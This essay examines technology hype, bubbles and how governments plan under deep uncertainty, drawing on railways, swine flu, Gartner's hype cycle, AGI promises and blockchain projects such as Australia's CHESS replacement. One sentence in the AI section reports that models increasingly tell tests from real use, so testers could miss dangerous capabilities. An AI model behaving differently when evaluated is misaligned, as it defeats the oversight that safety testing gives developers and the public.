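# Technology hype and how governments plan for transformative technologies

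## Why governments must plan before they know what a technology will do

Governments regularly have to prepare for technologies whose effects nobody can yet measure. They must decide whether to fund the technology, regulate it, train people to use it, guard against it or leave it alone, and they get conflicting advice from companies with something to sell, investors with money at stake, researchers and critics. The British Parliament faced this problem with railways in the 1840s, and most governments face it now with artificial intelligence (AI). Laws, power stations and training schemes take years to put in place, so officials cannot delay every commitment until the disagreement ends.

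### Hype, bubbles and transformation

Hype is promotion and shared expectation that go beyond the evidence for what a technology can do. A hyped claim may still turn out to be true. The consultancy Gartner draws the rise and fall of expectations over time as a five-phase curve called the hype cycle.

"AI hype" has no agreed meaning. For *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reviewed the literature and interviewed colleagues and specialists in the EU. Some interviewees meant start-ups with valuations far above their profits. Others meant spending on data centres that had outrun revenue, organisations that put an AI label on work that has little to do with AI, or doubts about how soon new capabilities would arrive. Published definitions vary as much. One covers any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support, while another treats hype as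 a collective mood of anticipation that promotion creates. Two advisers can therefore agree that AI is overhyped but disagree about what a ministry needs to know, because one thinks the shares cost too much and the other thinks the software does not work.

"Bubble" is a narrower term for a rise in asset prices that later earnings do not justify, usually followed by a sharp fall. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount in *Bubbles and Crashes* that a share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company of its day, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even with dividends included, the price did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, and by then the company made most of its money from television.

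A transformative technology is one that radically changes welfare, wealth or power across a society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is unclear how radical the change must be. Existing definitions of transformative AI range from changes that AI is already making in particular industries to a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

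Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort claims that a technology is transformative into three levels. A technology at the lowest level has an extreme effect on one important part of life. One at the middle level spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did; economists call this a general purpose technology, meaning one with many uses and many side effects on other industries. One at the highest level changes the course of human welfare, which they think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. They require the change at every level to be practically irreversible, so that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. A minister who hears that AI "will be transformative" should ask which level the speaker means, because the lowest might call for a new regulator in one field and the highest for a different tax system.

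A technology changes little until people use it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies, can be very slow. An estimated 3.7 billion people still do not use the internet, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Three questions that people run together

New technologies have historically raised three separate questions: whether the assets are overpriced, whether the technology works and will spread, and whether it could do great harm. Public argument tends to treat these as one question, with believers answering yes to the last two and sceptics pointing to the first.

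British railways in the 1840s were a financial disaster but a lasting technology. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that investors put about £44 million into building them in 1847, the peak year, when the whole national government budget was about £50 million. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Owners kept building through the slump because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. In 1855 the *Economist* judged the railways an honour to the country as engineering but "great failures" commercially.

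The internet followed the same pattern. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how the stock market valued eToys, an online shop that was deliberately losing money to build its brand, at $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35 per cent more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. The company went bankrupt the following year, but online shopping kept growing. The chapter *the bubble triangle* lists bicycles, cars and fibre optics as other transformative technologies that came with bubbles.

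A technology can also succeed without a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 technologies, some with bubbles and some without. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. The US government developed the first ones in secret with public money, so the public had no shares in the project to bid up, and the stock market gave no sign of what was coming. Yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as their example of a technology that transformed warfare and international relations without having wide economic uses.

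AI's own past is a fair example of promotion followed by retreat. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count two "AI winters", periods when interest and confidence fell, one after the excitement that began in the 1950s and another after the boom of the 1980s. Neither was final, which is a reason for caution about declaring any technology dead. American nuclear power declined even though the reactors worked, because borrowing costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecasters had expected. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine more, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the cause of the decline, did not happen until 1979.

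A technology can do great harm without being profitable or widely used. Nuclear weapons can do so even if only a handful of states have them. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm too large for normal recovery, insurance or compensation to suffice. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) sets a higher bar for global catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of events consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and deliberate or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies.

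The three answers affect one another. A crash would reduce funding for further development, and a technology that firms never adopt will eventually lower its sellers' share prices. But the influence is limited. A fall in AI share prices would matter a great deal to a finance ministry but would be weak evidence about whether existing models could help someone build a weapon.

The question about prices is also harder than it looks. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the mid-1830s, about half the size of the one in the 1840s, and it also collapsed. A few years later, people concluded that it had collapsed too early, because projects begun during the boom were making money. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to that experience, since investors had already seen the sceptics proved wrong once.

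### Two ways to be wrong

A government planning for a new technology usually faces deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. A motor insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk, because it knows roughly how many drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. The definition of deep uncertainty in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results, so two experts with the same data could still recommend opposite policies.

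A government that must plan before it knows what a technology will do can prepare for something that never comes or fail to prepare for something that does. Public health has a well-documented case of each.

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It was similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests indicated that it had passed between more than 200 recruits. President Gerald Ford accepted a plan to offer vaccine to the entire US population at a budgeted cost of $137 million, and health workers immunised 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never arrived. Officials stopped the programme in December after doctors reported what looked like an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among the vaccinated (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination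 Program*).

David Sencer ran the federal Center for Disease Control at the time, recommended the programme and lost his job over it, so the article is partly a defence. It concludes that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. A rough calculation gives this some support. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1968 influenza pandemic at $3.9 billion. A programme that prevented a loss of that size would have paid for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent, or above about 7 per cent if it prevented only half the loss. This calculation leaves out the injuries, the resources diverted from other health risks, and the damage to public trust. It also considers the threat in isolation. A government that overreacted to every unlikely but severe danger would soon run out of money, and people would stop listening to it.

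Governments can also prepare too little, or for the wrong threat. Before Covid-19, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), the judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the *Module 1 report* that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government had planned for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers almost entirely abandoned it when the coronavirus arrived. Officials had no system for testing and tracing that they could scale up. Hallett explains that preparation costs money now, for an event that may never occur, and that politicians have more immediate problems. But the government also failed to imagine that a different kind of pandemic might arrive, and spending more on the same influenza plan would not have fixed that.

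Hansen and Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and extra maize planting against a crop disease that did not return. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

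That conclusion is stronger than the count allows. Replying to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, which would hide false alarms. The study's definition of a false alarm also favors a low count, because it requires high scientific confidence that the danger was absent and leaves out unsettled cases. And because the 88 cases came from critics' lists, not a sample of all precautionary decisions, they can't be used to estimate how often such decisions are false alarms. The study still supports the more modest conclusion that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms, but nobody knows how common real ones are.

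Waiting for certainty is a decision with its own consequences, as the swine flu case shows. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and in March 1976 they had just finished the next season's supply. The farms had not yet slaughtered their roosters, as they did every year, but once they did, production could not resume for several months. Waiting for more cases would therefore have delayed the vaccine. One member of the advisory committee suggested a middle course, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. This would have kept protection available and spared healthy people the side effects. Those who favoured immediate vaccination feared that distribution would then take too long. The committee's minutes contain no real discussion of the alternative.

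### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI poses the same problem at greater speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma" because systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may therefore entrench measures that do not work, while those that act late may leave people exposed.

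AI capabilities are real and growing fast. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a leading model completes about half the time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, puts this length at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, and reports early signs that it could rise to weeks. The length depends heavily on the standard of success. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the length of tasks that AI agents complete reliably at about half an hour.

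AI has spread quickly by historical standards, but very unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that usage exceeded half the population in some countries but was probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Despite this uneven adoption, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

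Tests for harmful capabilities have become less dependable. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built five scenarios on these three paths. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 in the slowest scenario, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in the fastest. GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and British departments are to test their policies against all five.

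## How hype forms and how often it follows the hype cycle

Hype changes what people do long before anyone knows whether it is justified. A firm that expects a technology to succeed hires people to work on it, and a ministry that expects the same may fund a laboratory. Sociologists have studied this effect since the early 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Gartner's hype cycle is a simpler and much better known account of hype, but most technologies on Gartner's own charts do not seem to follow it.

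### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. Suppose a laboratory says it can build a much better battery within five years. The promise wins a grant, and the laboratory has to organise its work around that battery because its funders expect one. Rival laboratories start similar projects so as not to fall behind, and governments do the same when they think another country is ahead. Eventually few people still ask whether the battery is worth having, because everyone is arguing about how to get it sooner.

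Van Lente's largest example was the worldwide race for high-definition television. A decade later, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) listed the analogue version among the technologies that had failed before reaching widespread use, because digital television replaced it. The example shows that competitors can all be sure they need a technology and still back the wrong version of it.

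Expectations matter most before there is a product to sell. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that such a project must keep its investors while nobody can yet show that it is useful. Money raised on a promise gives researchers time to work, which may or may not narrow the gap between promise and performance. Shared expectations also help people coordinate. Joly and Le Renard (2021) note that a promise can lead many separate organisations to plan for the same future, which makes that future more likely. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treat expectations as a cause of technical change as well as a forecast of it.

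Many people gain from promises about a technology before anyone can test them. Founders use the promises to raise money. Linden and Fenn say venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, should invest while excitement is rising and may want to sell at the peak. An early investor can therefore profit from a technology that never works. Journalists get a story about the breakthrough and later another about the failure. Researchers get grants and a reason to describe their existing work in fashionable terms. A ministry gets a programme to announce and an argument for a bigger budget.

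Analysts earn money by interpreting hype for others. WHYY's *Believe the hype* put the price of Gartner's detailed report at $7,500 and described its buyers as mostly entrepreneurs and large companies, perhaps with some hedge funds. The costs of hype tend to fall on those who come later, including investors who buy at peak prices and customers who buy the first products. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected its chip to cost about $5 eventually.

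Hype can form without anyone lying, and even without the technology changing. *Biomass boom or bubble?* (2016) follows advanced biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas, from the late 1970s through two cycles of hype and disappointment. It finds that expectations responded mainly to changes in the surrounding context and less to technical progress. An official would therefore have been wrong to infer from rising enthusiasm that the equipment had improved.

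Disappointment does not always discredit the promise either. When a technology fails, its promoters can blame too little money, too much regulation, or a society that was not ready. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, complains that people rarely examine the credibility of those who make such excuses. The excuses are sometimes correct, but a ministry learns nothing from one that a promoter would give whatever the cause of the failure.

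### Promises that nobody can soon refute

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that some promises go untested. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype surrounds a product or a breakthrough and fades when buyers are disappointed. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point. Almost nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment continue.

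The argument depends on several kinds of vagueness. Researchers disagree about what "general" means. Promoters say that AGI will cure diseases or find new energy sources without specifying how it would fit into a hospital or a power grid. Their predicted dates for AGI vary, and nobody knows what the business would be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that a broad promise survives failure more easily than a narrow one. The makers of a new insulin have little else to offer if it doesn't work, whereas a company selling general intelligence can move on to another application. In this account, venture capital makes the problem worse because investors encourage founders to overpromise.

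Parts of this are right. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their partnership by a threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold is easy to check, but it is not what most people have in mind when a company says it is close to general intelligence. A minister who accepts the term without a definition could later find that the company has met its profit target without producing anything the public would recognize as general intelligence, or has produced it without meeting the target.

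The claim that AGI promises are nearly impossible to verify is less convincing, because the paper lists several with dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", or roughly 2030 to 2035 if "a few" means two to four. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would soon join the workforce. This last prediction can already be checked. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed agents and that more than 60 per cent expected to do so within two years. Altman was right that agents would arrive, but most organisations had not yet deployed them.

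The same list counts against the paper's description of an "ever-receding" horizon. In 2011, Legg's date was 2028, 17 years away. If the horizon had receded by a year every year, people at DeepMind would have been talking about 2042 by 2025. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030, so the date had moved by about two years in 14. The comparison is rough, because the two men may not have meant quite the same thing and one of them gave a probability.

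Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that timelines often follow funding cycles and competitive pressure. This may well be true, but the paper is theoretical and relies on selected statements by prominent people. It has no comparison group of technologies promoted with precise promises, so it cannot show that vagueness sustained funding. Investors could also have been responding to results. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that ChatGPT's success made earlier claims about larger models more believable.

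Its premise that AGI is not technically feasible has also become less plausible. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that models can complete has grown rapidly. This does not establish general intelligence, but it is evidence about where the technology is heading, and people could collect it without waiting for the final outcome. The claim that present methods can never produce general intelligence is at least as hard to settle quickly as the promise that AGI will arrive. A promise is therefore not hype just because it is distant. A ministry can ask promoters to define what they are promising and to name results that should appear earlier, and give little weight to those who do neither.

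### How Gartner's curve works

The idea behind the hype cycle is older than Gartner's chart. In 1992 Howard Fosdick observed in an article that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. According to the technology writer David Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies had a future, and did not assume that every technology would recover from its early publicity. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph in a 1995 report. Colleagues and clients liked it, and Gartner turned it into an annual series.

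The hype cycle plots visibility or expectations against time. Gartner still divides it into five phases. The adoption figures below come from Linden and Fenn.

| Phase | What happens | Products and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity | Prototypes, usually with no usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply; a few successes get attention alongside many failures | Expensive first products and almost no adoption |
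| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5 per cent of the intended users |
| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers improve it | From under 5 to about 30 per cent |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30 per cent and rising |

Technologies move through these phases at very different speeds. Linden and Fenn estimate two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones such as email and the internet.

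Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the hype cycle curve. Early on they rely mainly on the amount of hype, because they know little else, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The curve therefore combines a measure of excitement with a measure of use, and its later recovery is partly a rise in use, which the early part did not measure.

A technology's placement on the curve also depends on the application. In 2003 Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition in call centres on the slope and speech recognition on desktop computers in the trough. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center has partly defended the curve, saying that it is not specifically based on data but that Gartner's judgments often match those of other elite observers. This agreement is some reassurance that the analysts are not eccentric, but it is weaker evidence that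 they are correct, since the other observers read the same publicity.

Gartner tells clients to use the charts to decide whether to adopt early, wait for a cost-benefit case, or hold off until others have shown results. Gerard quotes Fosdick as saying that groups as far away as the Tasmanian and Russian governments had used the curve to manage technological change.

### What happened to the technologies on the charts

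In 2003 Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies follow the hype cycle, reasoning that human nature stays the same while technologies differ. Researchers can check this claim by counting how many technologies have followed it.

Researchers have found the hype cycle surprisingly hard to confirm. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) was an early academic critique. In 2016, Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own technology databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. Belsunces Gonçalves cites their work for the criticism that the model is inaccurate, too simple, and misleading to people who use it to make decisions.

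In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that programmers stopped remarking on it, and "emergent computing", which people have mostly forgotten. It also showed speech recognition as nearly ready, decades too early.

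According to a summary by TechRecipe, more than 200 technologies had appeared on Gartner's charts, and only a few, including cloud computing, 3D printing and e-ink, had grown roughly as Gartner predicted. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the successes around them and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

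*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's placements and the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others, such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, became common without a crash. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not recover, and its examples included carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home.

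These are the best numbers available, but they are less reliable than they look. TechRecipe's summary lists cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that behaved as Gartner expected. *The Economist* says that cloud computing never had a bust and that home 3D printing never recovered. Part of the difference may be that industrial 3D printing succeeded and the household version did not, in which case the result depends on what one counts as a single technology. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that the data are "vibe-based", which seems fair.

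The main study cited against them does not contradict them. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, says that an analysis of 151 technologies showed most of them passing through all five stages. The abstract of that analysis, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen (2020), describes six ways of ranking technologies from Gartner's charts of 2008 to 2017 and gives a top ten led by augmented reality, human augmentation and quantum computing. It does not report what share completed the cycle. Ten years of charts would also be too short to follow a technology that takes 20 years to complete it. If the charts are the only data, the ranking can show where Gartner put a technology but not whether Gartner was right.

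Truong's evidence concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The study scored the mood of tweets during the 100 days after ChatGPT's release, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later, then settled near 0.27. Truong reads this as the whole hype cycle, including the plateau. But Gartner allows at least two years even for its fastest technologies. The 100 days ended in March 2023, and Gartner put generative AI at the peak that year, with two to five years to go before the plateau, as Neowin's *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations* reported. A small dip in the tone of tweets is not a collapse in expectations, and a rise, a fall and a slight recovery are common over three months.

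Generative AI's later course is a better test. By mid-2025, Gartner had placed the technology past the peak and heading for the trough. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) quotes the reasons: organisations spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, yet fewer than 30 per cent of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return.

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, looked for this decline in public data. They examined venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from Esade, the business school where one of them works. Media attention fluctuated, and website traffic dipped in mid-2023, possibly because students were on holiday, but the overall trend was upward. They describe the work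 as exploratory and suggest that a free tool aimed at individuals might skip some of Gartner's phases.

Their data are evidence against a general loss of interest. They do not show that Gartner was wrong about disappointed chief executives, because a company can be unhappy with last year's results and still spend more this year. Rising investment also does not show whether a technology has escaped the trough or has yet to reach it. Railway investment, for example, was still rising in 1847.

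By July 2026, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) had projected that virtual assistants and applications built on generative AI would soon reach the plateau. This fits the firm's 2023 forecast of two to five years, and Gartner deserves some credit for it. However, the 2023 forecast covered generative AI as a whole, while the new one covers particular products, and Gartner itself made both the prediction and the later placement.

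Gartner's categories also make the cycle difficult to disprove. Linden and Fenn describe fast-track technologies that bypass the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies that go through the cycle repeatedly, and "ghosts" that work but attract too few users. Others split, merge or are absorbed into other products. These descriptions are sensible, but a model that allows for all of them is consistent with almost any history. Belsunces Gonçalves finds a similar fault in promises about AGI.

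### Which technologies get onto a chart

Gartner chooses which technologies to chart, so they are not a random sample. Gartner (2016) said it distilled that year's emerging-technologies report from more than 2,000 technologies. A chart of 40 would cover about 2 per cent of them.

Analysts usually don't think of including a technology in a hype cycle until it has had publicity, so one that spreads quietly may appear late or never. Linden and Fenn admit that text messaging and instant messaging matured without many companies noticing. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without having been through a peak. Choosing technologies that already have publicity makes an early peak of hype look more common than it is.

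Gerard notes that some technologies vanish from later editions of the charts and others take their place. If the failures drop out and the successes stay, the right-hand side of each year's chart fills with survivors, and recovery looks normal. A reader can correct for this only by following every technology from its first appearance, as Mullany and *The Economist* tried to do. Even then, the result applies only to technologies that Gartner found interesting, which are mostly products for business computing, and it may be a poor guide to vaccines or reactors.

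### What a planner can infer from the trough

People often say that a technology is "in the trough of disillusionment" to reassure others that it will recover. Cryptocurrency promoters have done this for years. *The Economist*'s estimates imply that recovery is less likely than these reassurances suggest.

Of every 100 charted technologies, about 20 complete the cycle. If 40 per cent of those that enter the trough recover, and recovery means widespread adoption, then about 50 must have entered it, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20. The other 30 do not recover. On these assumptions, the base rate for recovery from the trough (how often it happened in comparable past cases) is about 40 per cent. Someone who takes the curve literally would put it near 100 per cent.

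Suppose a ministry is considering a £10 million training programme for a technology in the trough. The programme will bring benefits worth £20 million if the technology recovers and nothing if it does not. If recovery is certain, the ministry gains £10 million. If the chance of recovery is 40 per cent, the expected benefit is £8 million, so the ministry loses £2 million on average. It breaks even at 50 per cent. But if it can spend £2 million on preparation now and the other £8 million only after a recovery, it gains £2.8 million on average even at a 40 per cent chance, provided the delay does not reduce the benefits.

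The 40 per cent recovery figure could easily be too low, because *The Economist* counts technologies that have not recovered yet together with those that never will. In 2003 Linden and Fenn classed artificial intelligence as a phoenix and video on demand as a ghost. Anyone counting that year would have scored both as failures, but both later recovered. Some of today's failures will presumably recover too, though a late recovery is little help to a ministry that needs a result within five years.

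It is also unclear whether being in the trough is a bad sign, because that depends on how the other 50 technologies fared. If 25 of them came into wide use, their success rate was 50 per cent, and a technology in the trough has worse prospects than one outside it. If only ten did, the rate was 20 per cent, and being in the trough is a mildly good sign, perhaps because a technology has to be fairly promising to disappoint many people. *The Economist* says that "lots" of technologies succeeded without going through the hype cycle, but gives no figure.

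The trough is no better as a guide to timing, because a fast technology in it might be a year from mainstream use and a slow one 15 years away. The phase also doesn't show how the technology will affect jobs or safety, since customers' disappointment reflects their own returns. For AI agents, two figures are more useful to a planner than a phase label. Gartner expects organisations to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, which suggests the trough, but 17 per cent of organisations already use agents, which would put agents on the slope by Linden and Fenn's thresholds.

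Gartner defends the curve as mainly a guide to when to adopt a technology. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, and not to ignore it just because it has disappointed people. Before the trough, they say, even adventurous companies should adopt only what is strategically important to them, and others can wait and learn from early adopters' mistakes. They call the cycle an educational tool and say that methods that compare opportunities directly work better for setting priorities. According to Gerard, later editions of the cycle label technologies that will become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

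This advice is sensible for a company buying software, and would be even if no technology had ever followed the curve. It applies less well to government. A company that waits can copy its competitors' successes and avoid their mistakes. A ministry can do the same when it buys software for its own offices, but when it regulates a technology or protects people from it, when it has to be ready depends on when other people adopt the technology.

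## What the comparison with cryptocurrency shows and what it does not

People often compare a new technology with a single earlier one instead of asking how often hyped technologies succeed. AI's critics frequently choose cryptocurrency, digital tokens that people can own and trade without a bank keeping the accounts. The comparison is quite useful for predicting how promoters and investors will behave, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do. Many who use it also forget how much of cryptocurrency survived.

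### How an argument from analogy works

Someone arguing from analogy lists the features that a present case shares with a past one and infers that the present case will end the same way.

One argument holds that AI will fade because earlier technologies that attracted heavy investment and grand predictions did. One example is the non-fungible token (NFT), a digital record of who owns a picture or some other collectible. *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024) reports that NFT sales fell more than 90 per cent from their 2021 peak. Another is the metaverse, a planned virtual world for work and leisure. *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy* (Lipnickas, 2025) puts Meta's spending on it at more than $40 billion before the company abandoned the idea.

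Internet companies' share prices crashed, but the internet still went on to change commerce, so someone who compares AI to the internet will expect the same of AI. Someone who compares it to electricity will expect a long wait, because buildings needed new wiring before people could use electricity in them. The facts about AI are the same in all these arguments, so the choice of past case determines the conclusion.

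A shared feature is evidence of failure only if it was more common among past failures than among successes. In an invented example, 40 of 100 past technologies succeeded and 60 failed. If promoters made extravagant claims for 30 of the successes and 45 of the failures, then 30 of the 75 extravagantly promoted technologies succeeded. That is 40 per cent, the same as for the whole group, so the promotion is no evidence either way. If 30 of the successes but only 15 of the failures had many repeat customers early on, then two-thirds of the 45 technologies with repeat customers succeeded, so having them is evidence of success. Most comparisons between AI and crypto rely on features that, like the extravagant claims in this example, do not help to distinguish successes from failures.

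An analogy also needs a past case that has ended, and cryptocurrency hasn't. According to Sloan, crypto start-ups raised close to $50 billion in 2021 and 2022 but less than $10 billion in 2023. An observer at the end of 2023 could reasonably have concluded that cryptocurrency was finished, but the market reached a record high less than two years later.

### The boom of 2017 and the plans for public ledgers

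Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, dates from 2008. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. Software groups new transactions into blocks and ties each block to the earlier ones with a cryptographic signature, so other participants soon notice if someone alters an old entry. Anyone who solves a computing puzzle can add a block and earn new bitcoins. This design lets strangers agree on who owns what without trusting a central bookkeeper.

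In 2017 a company could raise its share price by announcing a move into blockchain. Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company, did so and renamed itself Long Blockchain. Its shares rose more than 380 per cent during the day, according to America's Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2021), which charged three people with insider trading. One of them had bought 35,000 shares within hours of receiving the confidential news and sold them within two hours of the announcement, for a profit of more than $160,000. The SEC revoked the registration of the company's shares in February 2021 after finding that its blockchain business "never became operational", Crowdfund Insider reported in *US SEC Suspends Trading of Iced Tea Company that Pivoted to Blockchain*.

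Governments had become interested before that boom. In January 2016 Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, published *Distributed Ledger Technology*, which focused on the shared ledger underneath Bitcoin rather than the currency itself. He thought such ledgers could help governments collect taxes, pay benefits, issue passports, register land and share health records. He made eight recommendations, including that ministers lead the work and cities run trials. He acknowledged that researchers had yet to solve problems of privacy, security, performance and scale. But he warned that a government that waited for "perfect" solutions would miss the chance to shape the technology, and that Britain might lose economically.

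Officials hear much the same warning about AI today. The Observer's columnist welcomed Walport's report but was startled that civil servants had written that a ledger could "revolutionise services". It sounded like a founder pitching to investors. The Government Office for Science, which organised Walport's review, has been more careful with AI, and its 2026 scenarios allow for both slow and fast progress.

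The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted more than 200 government blockchain initiatives in 46 countries in 2018. It later concluded in *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government* that the technology had had minimal impact on the public sector and that few projects had moved beyond small pilots. StateScoop reported that Delaware's blockchain programme, begun in 2016, produced software that the state never used.

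There were exceptions. Estonia uses a ledger with restricted access to check that nobody has tampered with government records, a practice it adopted after a major cyberattack in 2007. *Global Adoption and Impact of Blockchain Technology in Government* (2026), a research review, cites an analysis of 167 public projects that found gains in administrative efficiency. It also cites a study of 165 European projects, but that study recorded expected rather than actual benefits. The review describes overall adoption as cautious and fragmented, and notes that critics say a well-run ordinary database would often have been enough.

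### The Australian exchange's replacement system

The most expensive lesson came from the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), which runs CHESS, a system that records who owns shares and exchanges them for money after a trade. In December 2017 ASX announced that it would replace the system, then about 25 years old, with a blockchain-style ledger. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, the launch date moved from April 2021 to April 2023. On 10 February 2022 ASX said the project was on track. The next day the market regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), assured a parliamentary committee that the technology "has actually been built".

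Within seven weeks ASX warned of another delay. It later hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software, which Accenture found was 63 per cent complete. ASX paused the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. Other firms lost money too. The share registry Computershare had kept more than 60 people on the project for over five years, and a third of the members of one stockbrokers' association reported combined costs of A$69 million. In 2026 a court fined ASX A$20.5 million for telling the market that the project was "progressing well", according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). The first part of a redesigned replacement went into operation that April.

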